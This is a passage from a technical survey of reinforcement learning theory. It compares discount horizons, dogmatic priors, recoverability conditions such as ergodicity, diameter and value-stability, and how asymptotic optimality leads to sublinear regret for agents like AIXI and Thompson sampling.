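| Bounded | 0.99^t | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
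| Sublinear | e^(−√t)/√t | nearly 100% | 92% | 22% | 2.5% |
| Linear | 1/(t(t+1)) | 33% | 0.5% | 0.005% | 0.00005% |

The linear horizon does best here, although no deterministic policy succeeds under it when experiments have to grow with the agent's age. A geometric agent with γ = 0.999999 loses only 0.5 per cent to exploration at every age, but this loss never shrinks. Hutter's condition is that the ratio γ_(t+1)/γ_t approaches 1, so any fixed number of steps eventually has a negligible share of the weight. The exploration phase can even grow, if slowly enough, and the estimates then become exact in the limit.

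As the section on guarantees explained, no single agent could follow all these policies, because it would keep restarting its experiments. Hutter uses them only as a yardstick for the Bayes-optimal policy. Write w_t(ν) for the agent's belief in environment ν at time t. The Bayes-optimal policy has the highest value averaged over environments with these beliefs as weights, so its average shortfall cannot exceed that of the yardstick policy. Its shortfall in the true environment μ is one term of that average, which gives

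w_t(μ) × (gap of the Bayes-optimal policy in μ) ≤ sum over ν of w_t(ν) × (gap of the yardstick policy in ν).

If the yardstick policy comes within 0.005 of the optimum in every environment and the agent's belief in the true one is 0.1, the agent's gap is at most 0.05. The gap goes to zero as the right-hand side does, provided that the agent's belief in the true environment does not also go to zero. Hutter shows that the expected value of 1/w_t(μ) never rises, so a belief that starts at 0.1 has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever falling below 0.001.

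This second half of the proof doesn't depend on states or transitions. For any countable class of environments, if some sequence of policies closes the gap after every history, the Bayes-optimal policy closes it too. Leike calls the theorem a source of great confusion because Hutter's later book left unclear which histories it covers. The policies in the sequence must do well on the history that the Bayesian agent produces. If they do well only on the history of an agent that explores more, the theorem shows only that a Bayesian agent would act well after that history.

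### Giving up too early

Suppose an agent has two buttons. The left button gives a reward of 1/2 and leaves the agent where it is. The right button sends it round a loop of 1,000 steps that ends where it started. The agent believes there is a 99 per cent chance that the loop gives no reward and a 1 per cent chance that it gives a reward of 1 at every step. Both possible environments are ergodic, since the agent can visit every state any number of times.

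With γ = 0.99, pressing right has an expected value of about 0.01, and pressing left forever has a value of 0.5. The agent presses left and learns nothing from doing so, so it makes the same choice at every later step. If the loop does give reward, the agent's gap is 1/2 at every step.

For an agent with the linear-horizon discount, the loop takes up 1,000/(t + 1,000) of the remaining weight at step t. Once this share drops below 1/99, just after step 98,000, trying the loop once is better than never trying it. A geometric agent with γ = 0.99999 would press right at its first step. But if the loop took a million steps, the geometric agent would never press right, whereas the linear-horizon agent would do so after about 98 million steps. The theorem therefore needs a horizon that keeps growing, because a long but fixed horizon can still be too short for the loop.

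Leike points out that with a bounded horizon, the Bayes-optimal policy isn't asymptotically optimal even in ergodic finite-state processes, because a prior can lock the agent into a habit. If the agent expects a punishment for deviating that lasts longer than its horizon, this deters it as much as a permanent punishment would.

The same effect determines when the agent gives up in the lever example by Cohen and colleagues from the section on traps. The left lever always gives a reward of 1/2, and the right lever starts to give a reward of 1 at an unknown step or never. After an unsuccessful pull at step n, the agent's belief that the right lever will ever give a reward is 1/(n + 3). For a geometric agent, one more pull is worthwhile only if this belief exceeds (1 − γ)/(2 − γ). The agent therefore permanently abandons the right lever after its first unsuccessful pull at or beyond roughly step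 1/(1 − γ), which is step 100 for γ = 0.99 and step 1,000,000 for γ = 0.999999.

With the linear horizon, the agent never abandons the lever. A single pull at step t uses only about 1/(t + 1) of its remaining weight, so the loss from a pull falls about as fast as the chance of success. Once t is slightly more than twice the step of the last unsuccessful pull, pulling once more is better than never pulling again. Hutter's theorem doesn't cover this example, because the lever's behaviour changes with time. The growing horizon still helps, because each test takes a single step at any age.

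### Worlds where patience is no help

If the tests themselves get longer, the Bayesian agent fails at every horizon. Orseau (2010) proved in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* that Hutter's Bayesian agent AIXI is sometimes suboptimal, and extended this result to agents with infinite horizons and to any fixed prior. Leike's version of the proof works for every computable discount function, so it covers bounded, sublinear and linear horizons.

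The proof uses a world with a safe action that always gives a reward of 1/2 and an exploratory action that starts an expedition. If the agent sets out at step t, it gets no reward until only 1/t of the discount weight that remained at step t is left, and then it returns. An expedition that starts at step 1,000 takes 688 steps with γ = 0.99 and 999,000 steps with the linear horizon.

Suppose the agent sets out infinitely often. Each time, its true value at departure is at most 1/t. A Bayesian agent's predictions about the results of its own behaviour become accurate, so its estimate of its value at these moments must also approach zero. But the agent always assigns some probability to the true environment. If that probability is at least 0.02, the safe action has an expected value of at least 0.01, and the agent would choose it over an expedition it values at 0.001. So the expeditions must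 eventually end, and the agent then takes the safe action forever.

Suppose a second world is the same until some time after the last expedition, when the exploratory action begins to give a reward of 1 at every step. The agent never finds out, so from then on its gap is exactly 1/2 and it isn't even weakly optimal. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect", in which the agent decides that what it has is good enough and that further exploration isn't worth the expected loss of reward. His follow-up, *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013), maintains that this is still the most rational behaviour. That seems right if rationality means maximising expected value under one's prior. In that case the result counts against requiring asymptotic optimality at least as much as it counts against AIXI.

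The agent comes back from every expedition, so no trap in this world stops it from exploring. Hutter's theorem fails here because the expeditions get longer as the horizon does, so the reward lost to them never becomes negligible.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the prior can do more damage than this. They start from any computable policy π, such as "always press left", and any universal prior, meaning one that gives every computable environment some probability. From these they build a new universal prior that holds AIXI to π. They call it the dogmatic prior, and it mixes two predictions:

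- The world behaves as the old prior predicts.
- The world behaves as the old prior predicts while the agent follows π, but any departure from π leads to a reward of 0 forever.

The second prediction gets 1/ε times the weight of the first, for a small ε. With ε = 0.01, the agent is about 99 per cent sure that disobedience means disaster. The expected value of departing from π is then at most 0.0099, even if the agent assigns the other 1 per cent to getting the maximum reward. So it obeys for as long as it expects more than 0.01 from obeying. Experience does not change these weights, because the two predictions are identical for everything that happens while it obeys. For example, an agent that expects 0.3 per step from pressing left will not find out that pressing right gives a reward of 1.

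The construction assumes nothing about the horizon except that the discount weights have a finite sum. The punishment is permanent and starts at once, so every agent loses the same share of value whatever its horizon, as with the bad door in the two-door example. In ergodic processes, a prior can include only temporary punishments, and any particular one eventually becomes worth risking as the horizon grows.

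A related construction by Leike and Hutter does depend on the horizon. Their agent cares only about its first m steps. Under its prior, a fresh coin toss that the agent cannot see decides at each of those steps whether its two buttons swap their effects. Every policy then has the same expected value, so AIXI could do anything and still count as optimal. The proof fails if the horizon is extended beyond m and the prior stays the same, because the coin tosses don't affect what the buttons do after step m.

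A bad prior does much less harm to a program that only predicts a sequence. Its beliefs don't affect what it observes, and replacing one universal prior with another changes the bound on its errors by at most a constant. AIXI lacks this protection because its beliefs guide its actions, which affect what it observes. Leike and Hutter conclude that without further assumptions about the prior, we cannot even say that AIXI succeeds in every bandit problem or every ergodic Markov decision process. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still describes AIXI as a theoretical gold standard for single agents, but repeats that a bad universal prior can keep it from ever acting optimally.

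The usual remedy is to add exploration. The agent could act purely to gather information until some step t and then switch to the Bayes-optimal policy. Leike shows that this would work if the switch came late enough, but the agent cannot tell when that is without knowing the true environment. Inq avoids the problem by never switching completely, but the guarantee in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* requires a bounded horizon. The guarantee for Hutter's agent, which has no added exploration, requires ergodic processes and an unbounded horizon, so neither theorem covers the other's case.

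### What length costs in finite time

All these results are asymptotic. Over a finite time, an agent that looks further ahead does need more observations, but how many more depends on what one counts.

The machine from the previous section gives a reward of 1 per step until it breaks for good. Suppose it breaks with probability 0.01 per step, and an agent with γ = 0.99 estimates its value by watching other machines of the same kind. The value is (1 − γ)/(1 − γ + γ × 0.01), or about 0.5. To estimate it to within about 0.1, the agent has to estimate the breakdown probability to within about 0.004, which typically takes about 620 steps of watching. With γ = 0.999 and a breakdown probability of 0.001, the agent has to estimate that probability to within 0.0004, which takes about 6,200 steps.

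Ten times the horizon therefore takes ten times the observations. The worst-case rule in the previous section required a hundred times as many because it did not use the fact that breakdowns are rare. For the machine's life to be comparable with the longer horizon, the breakdown probability has to be small, and the absolute error in an estimate of a small probability is small too. Both agents watch for about 6/(1 − γ) steps and see about six breakdowns.

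The same rate holds for finite Markov decision processes if the agent has a simulator in which it can try any action in any state. To find a policy whose normalised value is within ε of the optimum, the best algorithms need a number of samples of order

SA/((1 − γ)ε²),

apart from logarithmic factors. Researchers usually state the bound for the undivided discounted total, for which it becomes SA/((1 − γ)³ε²). Going from γ = 0.99 to γ = 0.999 then appears to make the problem a thousand times harder instead of ten times. Most of the difference comes from the unit, because an error of 1 is a tenth of the possible total of 10 when γ = 0.9, but only a thousandth of it when γ = 0.999.

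If one counts whole lives instead of steps, even the remaining growth can disappear. Researchers call such results "horizon-free". Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds*, obtain one from a standard algorithm. Their agent lives through K episodes of H steps each and returns to the same starting state after every episode. The total reward of an episode lies between 0 and 1, and the transition probabilities are the same at every step. The agent has a finite list of candidate models, one of which is correct, and repeats three moves:

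1. Keep every model that explains the data so far nearly as well as the best one does.
2. Among these models, find the one that allows the highest value, together with the policy that reaches it.
3. Follow that policy for one episode and add the result to the data.

With high probability, the agent's total loss over K episodes is at most of order

√(v × d × L) + d × L.

Here v is the sum, over all episodes, of the variance of the episode's total reward, so it is at most K. The number d is the "eluder dimension", which limits how often the candidate models can still differ noticeably on something new after agreeing on everything tried before. L is the product of log(KH) and log(KHN/δ), where N is the number of models and δ is the allowed probability of failure. Apart from a possible effect on d, the episode length H enters only through these logarithms. Over 10,000 episodes, raising H from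 100 to 1,000,000 increases log(KH) from 13.8 to 23.0, so for a given d and v, the first term grows by a factor of at most 1.7.

If the transitions are deterministic, the loss also grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes. For an agent that learns from a fixed collection of recorded episodes, the bound of Wang and colleagues depends on how well the recordings cover the behaviour of the policy the agent is trying to match, and it doesn't contain H. Horizon-free bounds go back to 2020, when researchers proved one that grows only logarithmically with H for processes with a small table of states and actions. By 2022 others had removed the logarithm for such tables, though at first their bounds grew faster with the number of states and actions.

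Wang and colleagues conclude that long-horizon planning isn't why reinforcement learning needs so much data, but this conclusion depends heavily on their assumptions. Limiting the total reward has the same effect as normalising the value, since the agent can lose at most 1 in an episode, however long it lasts. The restarts make every trap temporary, so an agent that chooses the wrong one of the two doors loses only a single episode.

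The list of models also has to stay manageable as episodes get longer. Suppose a lock opens after the correct sequence of n left or right presses. A display shows how many presses have been correct, and a wrong press blocks the lock until the next episode. An agent that remembers its mistakes fails at most n times, because each failure reveals one more correct press. With n = 20, it fails at most 20 times, whether an episode lasts 100 steps or 1,000,000. If the combination is as long as the episode, the number of failures can grow in proportion to H. The bound accounts for this growth through d, which can grow with n but never exceeds the number of state-action pairs, and through the logarithm of N, since there are 2^n possible combinations.

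### Learning without restarts

Kosoy proved bounds for an agent that never restarts, in a world without traps. The agent has a prior over a set of Markov decision processes that share the same finite sets of states and actions. It uses Thompson sampling and draws a new sample at fixed intervals.

Kosoy requires that in each of these processes, the best long-run value be the same from every state, so that no accident can reduce it. This is stricter than requiring that no action reduce the long-run value on average, the condition Kosoy had used in earlier work. Two quantities then determine how much the agent loses:

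- τ is the largest difference in total reward between starting in the best state and starting in the worst, in the limit as γ approaches 1. If the agent can get from any state to the best one in 50 steps on average, τ is at most 50.
- D measures the complexity of the set of processes. It is finite for any finite set, and it does not depend on γ.

As γ approaches 1, the expected loss of normalised value, averaged over the prior, is at most of order

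τ × D × √((1 − γ) × ln(1/(1 − γ))).

The square root is 0.21 for γ = 0.99, 0.030 for γ = 0.9999 and 0.0037 for γ = 0.999999. With τ = 50, the product of τ and the square root is still above 1 at γ = 0.9999, so the bound may not be useful until γ is very close to 1, but it does go to zero as γ approaches 1. If the set of processes is finite, the loss in each process also goes to zero, because the loss in a process with prior probability w is at most 1/w times the average. Such a set is therefore learnable in the sense defined in the section on guarantees.

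In an earlier bound of Kosoy's for deterministic environments, the loss was of order √(1 − γ) with restarts and (1 − γ)^(1/3) without them. For γ = 0.999999, these are 0.001 and 0.01. Hutter's loss over a life of m steps is also of cube-root order, m^(−1/3), with 1/m in place of 1 − γ. His exponent comes from separating exploration from everything else. An agent that explores for k steps loses a share k/m of its life, and its estimates are then off by about 1/√k. The two losses balance at k = m^(2/3), so an agent with a million steps to live explores for 10,000 of them and loses about 1 per cent to exploration and another 1 per cent to estimation error. Kosoy's newer bound avoids the cube root without restarts, including in random environments.

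A longer horizon helps in Kosoy's setting only because τ and D stay fixed while 1/(1 − γ) grows. If recovering from a mistake always took a tenth of 1/(1 − γ) steps, with no reward during that time, one mistake would reduce the agent's value by about 9.5 per cent at every γ close to 1. Orseau's agent stops exploring for the same reason, even in a world without traps. It can always return from an expedition, but whenever it sets out, the return takes up nearly all of its effective horizon. A longer horizon makes learning easier only if the agent has a restart or a way to recover, and if both recovery and the experiment take up a shrinking share of the horizon as it grows.

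## Recoverability assumptions compared

The positive results in the last section all rely on the agent being able to recover from mistakes, but they define recovery differently. Some theorists assume that the agent gets a fresh start from time to time, others that it can get from any state to any other, and others only that it can regain its earlier level of reward. A world can satisfy one of these assumptions and violate another, and whether one of them holds also depends on how far ahead the agent looks.

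### Restarts

With restarts, the agent returns to its starting state after every episode of H steps. Anything may happen within an episode, including the agent's destruction, so the assumption rules out only losses that outlast the episode. Leike observes that a program has no strong reason to explore carefully if it can always replay an Atari game.

A mistake can lose the agent at most the reward from the rest of the episode, so the episode length H limits the damage, as travel times do for an agent that never restarts. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) proves that every algorithm has a regret of at least order H√(SAT) in some environment with S states and A actions, where T is the total number of steps over all episodes. This bound applies when the transition probabilities may differ at each step of an episode, which gives the agent H times as many to learn. If they are the same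 at every step, the bound is of order √(HSAT).

### Getting from any state to any other

"Ergodic" refers to several different conditions. In Leike's thesis, a finite process is ergodic if every policy gets from any state to any other in a finite expected number of steps. *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (Ryabko and Hutter, 2008) requires only that some policy visit every state infinitely often, as does Hutter's theorem on growing horizons. Cohen and colleagues require that a suitable policy can get from any state to any other with probability 1.

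For finite processes, the condition of Cohen and colleagues is equivalent to Hutter's. If there is a route between any two states, an agent that acts at random will visit every state infinitely often. Leike's condition is much stronger. Suppose a robot can move between two rooms or stay where it is. Some policies visit both rooms infinitely often, but a robot that always stays put never visits the second room, so the process is ergodic in Hutter's sense but not in Leike's. Leike's condition excludes any world where an agent can choose to stay in one part forever, even if it could leave.

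A less ambiguous name for the weaker condition is "communicating". A finite process is communicating if its diameter D is finite, where

D = max over states s and s′ of (min over policies π of the expected number of steps from s to s′ under π).

In such a process, the best long-run average reward is the same from every state, as *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2019) notes. An accident can delay the agent by D steps on average, but it cannot lower the average reward the agent can still achieve.

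Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the diameter and proved the lower bound from the section on guarantees: for any algorithm, there is an environment in which its regret over T steps is at least of order √(DSAT). Ignoring the constant factor, with 10 states, 2 actions and a diameter of 10, the bound is about 14,000 after a million steps, or 0.014 per step. Raising the diameter to 1,000 multiplies the bound by ten.

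A process with one good state and one bad state shows where D comes from. The good state gives a reward of 1 per step, the bad state gives 0, and the agent leaves either state with a small probability δ at each step. The diameter is then about 1/δ, and the agent spends half its time in each state. In the bad state, one action raises the chance of leaving to δ + ε, but the agent doesn't know which one. An agent that always takes that action in the bad state earns about ε/(4δ) more per step.

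To tell δ from δ + ε, the agent has to try an action about δ/ε² times. In a larger process of this kind, the special action may be any of about SA combinations of a state and an action, so the search takes about SAδ/ε² steps. If ε is about √(SAδ/T), the search takes the agent's whole life of T steps, and the agent loses about

T × ε/(4δ) = √(SAT/δ)/4, or about √(DSAT)/4.

Slow travel increases the loss from not using the special action. For a given ε, this loss is ε/(4δ) per step, which grows in proportion to D. But the agent also needs fewer tries to detect the action, about δ/ε², so the worst-case regret grows only in proportion to √D.

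Jaksch and colleagues also gave an algorithm with regret of order DS√(AT), apart from logarithmic factors. This exceeds the lower bound by a factor of √(DS), which is 10 in the example with a diameter of 10. For some years it was unclear whether a better algorithm could close this gap. In *REGAL* (2012), Bartlett and Tewari claimed a lower bound proportional to the "one-way diameter", the longest expected time needed to reach the best state, rather than to the square root of a diameter. *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) found that the published proof did not establish this claim, and conjectured instead that some algorithm achieves √(DSAT) apart from logarithmic factors.

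*Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* claims to provide such an algorithm. *Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning by Evaluating the Optimal Bias Function* (2019) also proves a bound of this order, but only for very long lifetimes. With 10 states, 2 actions and a diameter of 10, its theorem applies only after more than 10^50 steps.

These bounds describe the worst environment for a given T. In a fixed communicating environment, regret can eventually grow as slowly as log T. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) shows that the smallest possible coefficient of log T is at most of order SAD³/Δ², where Δ is the gap between the best and next-best long-run average rewards. The paper suggests that SAD²/Δ might be enough but leaves the proof to future work.

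In a weakly communicating process, there may also be states that the agent eventually leaves for good whatever it does. For example, a robot might start its life in a packing crate and be unable to climb back in. The diameter is infinite because no route leads back to the crate, but the robot loses nothing by this. (Leike's definition of "weakly communicating" requires a route between any two states, which most authors would call communicating.)

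*REGAL* extends the bound of Jaksch and colleagues to weakly communicating processes and replaces D with the span, the largest difference in long-run total reward between any two starting states. The span is τ in Kosoy's bound. It never exceeds D when every state can be reached from every other and rewards lie between 0 and 1, and it can be much smaller. If the agent can earn the same reward wherever it is, the span is zero even if crossing the world takes 1,000 steps.

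### Recovering reward instead of states

An agent doesn't need to return to an earlier state if it can earn as much where it is now. Ryabko and Hutter therefore state their conditions in terms of long-run average reward, without assuming finitely many states, or any states at all. They call an environment recoverable if, after any finite history, some policy still achieves the best long-run average that was available at the start. (Where an average keeps fluctuating, they use the highest level to which it keeps returning.)

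This condition allows recovery to take arbitrarily long, which is a problem for an agent that must keep exploring. Suppose an agent earns 1 per time step at the foot of an endless staircase and nothing on the stairs, and each stair it climbs takes one more step to descend. After 1,000 steps at the foot, it climbs for 1,000 steps to look for something better, finds nothing, and takes 1,000 steps to come back. Its average reward is now 1/3. If it stays at the foot from then on, the average reaches 0.99 at step 200,000.

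The agent can always recover like this, so the staircase is recoverable. But if it keeps making expeditions that each last as long as its life up to that point, the average keeps falling back to 1/3. Ryabko and Hutter constructed essentially this world to show that an environment can be recoverable without being value-stable, a stronger condition that requires recovery to be fast enough.

To explain it, they compare two people. B has acted optimally from the start, while A has made k possibly bad moves and has only now learned how the world works. The environment is value-stable if A has a policy for which

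P(B's reward − A's reward over the next n steps > d(k, ε) + nε) ≤ φ(n, ε).

B's reward here is a fixed number, roughly an optimal agent's expected reward. The reward lost in recovering, d(k, ε), must grow more slowly than k. The term nε allows for a small shortfall per step, and the probabilities φ(n, ε) must have a finite sum over n for every ε. The same d and φ must work for every history of k moves, so no history may be much harder to recover from than the others.

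Finite processes that are ergodic in Hutter's sense are value-stable, because the agent can get back to a good state in an expected number of steps that doesn't depend on k. Tasks in which the agent only predicts a sequence are also value-stable, because its past errors don't affect what comes next. A staircase has infinitely many states, but it is still value-stable if a single action takes the agent from any stair to the foot.

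### What value-stability gives

Ryabko and Hutter prove that, for any countable class of value-stable environments, a single policy achieves the best possible long-run average reward in all of them with probability 1. They had already published this theorem in *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence* (2006), where they called the condition "strong value-stability". The same policy works for an infinite life, whereas Hutter's earlier result on average reward used a different policy for each lifespan. The theorem does not bound how long learning takes.

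In deterministic environments, the policy works through a list of candidates:

1. It adopts the first environment on the list that agrees with its history, and acts on it until its average reward is close to what that environment promises.
2. It then tries the first remaining environment that promises a higher average, and acts as if that one were true.
3. If the higher average does not appear, it drops the more promising environment. If it does appear, the policy goes back to the first environment and repeats the test with a smaller tolerance.

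Two environments with different best averages can't both pass these tests forever, so one eventually fails. The agent can space its trials far enough apart that each one hardly affects the average, because recovery eventually takes up less than any fixed share of its age.

If the environments are merely recoverable, Ryabko and Hutter can still guarantee that the average reward comes arbitrarily close to the best one infinitely often. This guarantee is much weaker, since an agent on the staircase can meet it while its average repeatedly falls to 1/3.

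They also show that the theorem fails if the reward lost during recovery may be proportional to k. Their counterexample, with rewards halved to fit the scale from 0 to 1, has two buttons, a and b. In the first world, a always gives 1/2 and b always gives 0. There is also one world for every number s, in which b starts to give 1 once the agent has pressed a at least s times and then pressed b more times in a row than it has pressed a in total.

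A policy that succeeds in all the worlds with a prize must make a sufficiently long run of b for every s. Until the prize appears, these worlds look exactly like the first one, so the policy makes the same runs there. At the end of each run it has pressed b more often than a, so its average reward is below 1/4, whereas always pressing a would give 1/2. Therefore no policy succeeds in all the worlds. This construction closely resembles the two worlds that Lattimore and Hutter later used for the linear horizon.

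The theorem therefore needs value-stability's limit on the reward lost during recovery, but an agent can succeed in some classes without it. If the first world is removed, the agent knows that a prize exists and can keep making longer runs of b until it finds the prize, even though none of the remaining worlds is value-stable.

The restriction to countable classes also matters. Predicting any fixed sequence is a value-stable task, but for every deterministic predictor, some sequence makes it err at every step. The class of all sequences is uncountable, and no policy succeeds on every sequence in it.

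### A condition on the world and the discount function

Ryabko and Hutter's definitions do not involve discounting. Leike and colleagues needed an assumption that would connect discounted value to regret, and they wrote it as

sup over π of |E[V*_μ(h_t) under π*_μ] − E[V*_μ(h_t) under π]| → 0 as t → ∞.

Here π*_μ is the policy that maximises discounted reward in the true environment μ, and V*_μ(h_t) is the optimal value from the history before step t. One agent follows π*_μ until step t, another follows the worst possible policy π, and both act optimally from then on. The assumption holds if the difference between their expected V*_μ(h_t) goes to zero as t grows.

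The absolute value bars around the difference matter because π*_μ can itself lead the agent into a trap. In the example from the section on traps, pressing a button gave an extra half-unit of reward at once and reduced all rewards to 0 after 100 steps. With γ = 0.9, the optimal policy presses at the first step, so its later value is 0, while an agent that has not pressed the button still has a value of about 0.55. Without the bars, the formula would allow this trap, because no other policy leaves the agent worse off than the optimal one.

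The discount function enters through V*_μ. Suppose a mistake costs 100 steps without reward, after which the agent earns 1 per step as before. The share of value it loses is 1 − Γ_(t+100)/Γ_t. With γ = 0.99, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 per cent at every date. With the sublinear-horizon discount e^(−√t)/√t, it is about

1 − e^(−(√(t+100) − √t)),

which is 39 per cent at t = 10,000, 5 per cent at a million and 0.5 per cent at a hundred million. The mistake and the world are the same in both cases, but the assumption fails under the first discount function and holds under the second.

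A larger γ reduces the loss but does not make it vanish over time, as the assumption requires. With γ = 0.9999, the loss is still 1 per cent after a trillion steps. Leike and colleagues point out that under geometric discounting, the environment would have to allow faster and faster recovery as time passes. A bandit still satisfies the assumption because a bad pull has no effect on later rewards.

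Every finite weakly communicating process satisfies the assumption if the horizon grows without limit. The agent needs a fixed number of steps on average to return to a good state, and these steps' share of the remaining weight goes to zero, as in Hutter's theorem. Leike and colleagues state this result even for partially observable processes. Their theorem on sublinear regret uses the assumption and an upper limit on how fast the horizon grows.

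### Three worlds to test the definitions

In the first test world, an agent earns 1 per step outside a room and nothing inside it. Once inside, the agent must push the door 100 times to open it, though it may also sit still. The second world is the staircase, where recovery can take as long as the agent's entire past. In the third, there is one action after which the agent can never earn anything again.

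| Condition | Room with a slow exit | Staircase | Fatal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ergodic in Leike's sense | no | no | no |
| Finite diameter | yes, D = 100 | no | no |
| Recoverable | yes | yes | no |
| Value-stable | yes | no | no |
| Leike and colleagues' assumption, γ_t = 0.99^t | no | no | no |
| The same with e^(−√t)/√t | yes | no | no |
| The same with 1/(t(t+1)) | yes | no | no |
| The same with about 1/(t ln² t) | yes | yes | no |

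The room isn't ergodic in Leike's sense because an agent can sit in it forever. On the staircase, the agent can get from any stair to any other, but the distances have no upper limit, so the diameter is infinite.

The result in the last row depends on the discount function. An agent that has climbed from the first step through step t needs about t steps to get back. Under the linear horizon, it loses half of its remaining discount weight on the way, whatever the value of t. Under the discount function 1/(t ln² t), whose horizon grows faster than linearly, the loss is about 5 per cent at step 1,000,000 and 2.4 per cent at step 10^12. The staircase therefore satisfies the assumption of Leike and colleagues under this discount function, although it is not value-stable.

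A world can also be value-stable and violate their assumption. Suppose that returning from a climb of k steps takes only √k steps. The world is value-stable because the return time grows more slowly than k. Under the discount e^(−√t)/√t, however, the horizon also grows in proportion to √t, so an agent that has climbed from the start loses about 39 per cent of its value by returning at any late date. Under the linear horizon, the loss is 0.1 per cent at step 1,000,000 and goes to zero over time.

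Only restarts help against the fatal action, by limiting the loss to one episode. Ryabko and Hutter offer a weaker guarantee for worlds without recovery. They replace the best average reward with the average the agent can still achieve after any history, however bad, and prove that some policy does at least that well, provided the agent can get back to this level quickly. The guaranteed average is 0.7 per step if the fatal action leaves the agent with 0.7 instead of 0.8, and zero if it leaves the agent with nothing.

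### Irreversible acts in limited tasks

Real environments contain many fatal actions. Leike's examples are a robot driving off a cliff and a person crossing the street at the wrong moment. People avoid such mistakes largely through reflexes and upbringing, but the learning algorithms he surveys can identify bad states only by visiting them. Cohen and colleagues object that assuming ergodicity means assuming that danger does not exist.

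A defender of the assumption can reply that it only has to hold within the agent's task. A chess program that loses a game can still play another. If a technician always comes to set a fallen warehouse robot upright, the technician is part of the robot's environment and the waiting time counts towards the diameter. An irreversible act also doesn't always violate the conditions based on reward. A robot that burns a sheet of paper cannot restore it, but the environment is still recoverable if the robot can earn as much reward without the paper. An environment may therefore count as recoverable only because the reward leaves out something that people cannot get back.

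The reply is convincing for chess but less so for the warehouse. Each condition has to hold after any sequence of actions the agent could take. The warehouse therefore needs more than a technician who can repair the usual accidents. The robot must also be unable to injure the technician, set fire to the building or break itself beyond repair. An engineer may be able to ensure this with fences and weak motors, but the theorem then assumes the safety that the engineering provides.

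A recoverability assumption may be true but of little use if recovery is slow. If repairs take a million steps, the diameter is at least a million. Ignoring its constant factor, the lower bound √(DSAT) then implies that with 10 states and 2 actions, the agent needs about two billion steps in the worst case before its average loss falls to 0.1 per step.

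## From recoverability to sublinear regret

An agent can close the gap to the optimal value and still have linear regret, as the robot in the pit does, because the gap counts only what the agent can still earn. In a recoverable environment, the agent can still earn nearly as much as if it had made no mistakes. Leike and colleagues used this to prove a theorem that leads from one criterion to the other. It has three conditions:

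- The policy π is asymptotically optimal in mean in the environment μ.
- μ satisfies their recoverability assumption, under which the expected optimal value late in life hardly depends on how the agent has acted.
- The discount weights γ_t are all positive and never increase, and the horizon H_t(ε) grows more slowly than t for every ε.

Under these conditions π has sublinear regret in μ, so R_m(π, μ)/m goes to zero.

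The theorem concerns one environment at a time, so it also applies to an agent that knows μ from the start and maximises its discounted reward there. For an agent that has to learn, Thompson sampling meets the theorem's first condition because it is asymptotically optimal in mean in every environment of a countable class. It therefore has sublinear regret in all the recoverable ones. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues restate both results in *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality*, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* still recommends Thompson sampling as a remedy for AIXI's failure to become asymptotically optimal.

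### A rival with a different past

Regret at step m compares π with the policy that earns the most in the first m steps. Call this rival ρ. There is a different ρ for each m, and it may have spent its life in a part of the world that π has never visited. The proof therefore compares what the two can expect from step t onwards:

value of ρ ≤ optimal value after ρ's past ≈ optimal value after π's past ≈ value of π.

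The inequality holds because no policy can achieve more than the optimal value from its own history. The next step follows from recoverability, because the expected optimal values after the two pasts are both close to that of an agent that has followed the best discounted policy from the start, and so are close to each other. The last step follows from optimality in mean.

Suppose that at some late step, each past leaves the agent within 0.01 of the informed agent's prospects, and π's expected gap is below 0.03. The rival's expected value then exceeds π's by less than 0.05. In general, for every ε there is a step t₀ from which the rival's lead in value stays below ε. The same t₀ works for every m because recoverability limits the damage from the worst possible past, and that limit applies to all the rivals.

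The comparison of the two pasts fails for the robot in the pit, because a rival that stayed out can still earn 0.8 per step while the robot can earn nothing.

### From discounted values to a total

Let d_k be the rival's expected reward at step k minus π's. The regret is d_1 + … + d_m, without any discounting, but the argument so far limits only discounted averages:

(γ_t d_t + γ_(t+1) d_(t+1) + …)/Γ_t < ε for every t ≥ t₀.

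A lemma closes this distance. If the discount function meets the conditions above and no d_k lies outside the range from −1 to 1, then

d_1 + … + d_m ≤ t₀ + ε(m − t₀ + 1) + ((1 + ε)/(1 − ε)) × H_m(ε).

The first term allows for losing everything before t₀, and the second for losing ε per step after that. The third arises because each discounted average also includes rewards after step m.

The proof adds the discounted sums that start at t₀, t₀ + 1, …, m, after multiplying each by a constant. The multiplier is 1/γ_(t₀) for the sum that starts at t₀, and 1/γ_t − 1/γ_(t−1) for the sum that starts at any later t. For example, if γ_t = 1/(t(t+1)), the later multipliers are 2t. Each difference d_k between t₀ and m then has a total weight of 1, because it has weight γ_k in every sum that starts at or before step k, and the multipliers of those sums add up to 1/γ_k.

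The proof needs the two simpler conditions on the discount function. If some γ_t were zero, the proof would divide by zero. If the weights ever rose, some multipliers would be negative, and an upper bound on a discounted sum would no longer give an upper bound on the total.

The combined sums also contain all the rewards after step m, with a total weight of Γ_(m+1)/γ_m. Because of these rewards, π can have the higher discounted value and still be far behind in total reward at step m, if the rival got ahead before then by ruining its own later prospects. Leike and colleagues allow for the worst case, in which the rival earns 0 and π earns 1 at every step after m. They show that Γ_(m+1)/γ_m is at most H_m(ε)/(1 − ε).

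The table gives the bound for ε = 0.05, m = 1,000,000 and t₀ = 10,000. The first two terms add up to about 59,500 in every row.

| Horizon | γ_t | H_m(0.05) | Bound on regret | As a share of m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | 0.99^t | 299 | about 59,800 | 6.0% |
| Sublinear | e^(−√t)/√t | about 6,000 | about 66,100 | 6.6% |
| Linear | 1/(t(t+1)) | 19,000,000 | about 21,060,000 | 2,106% |

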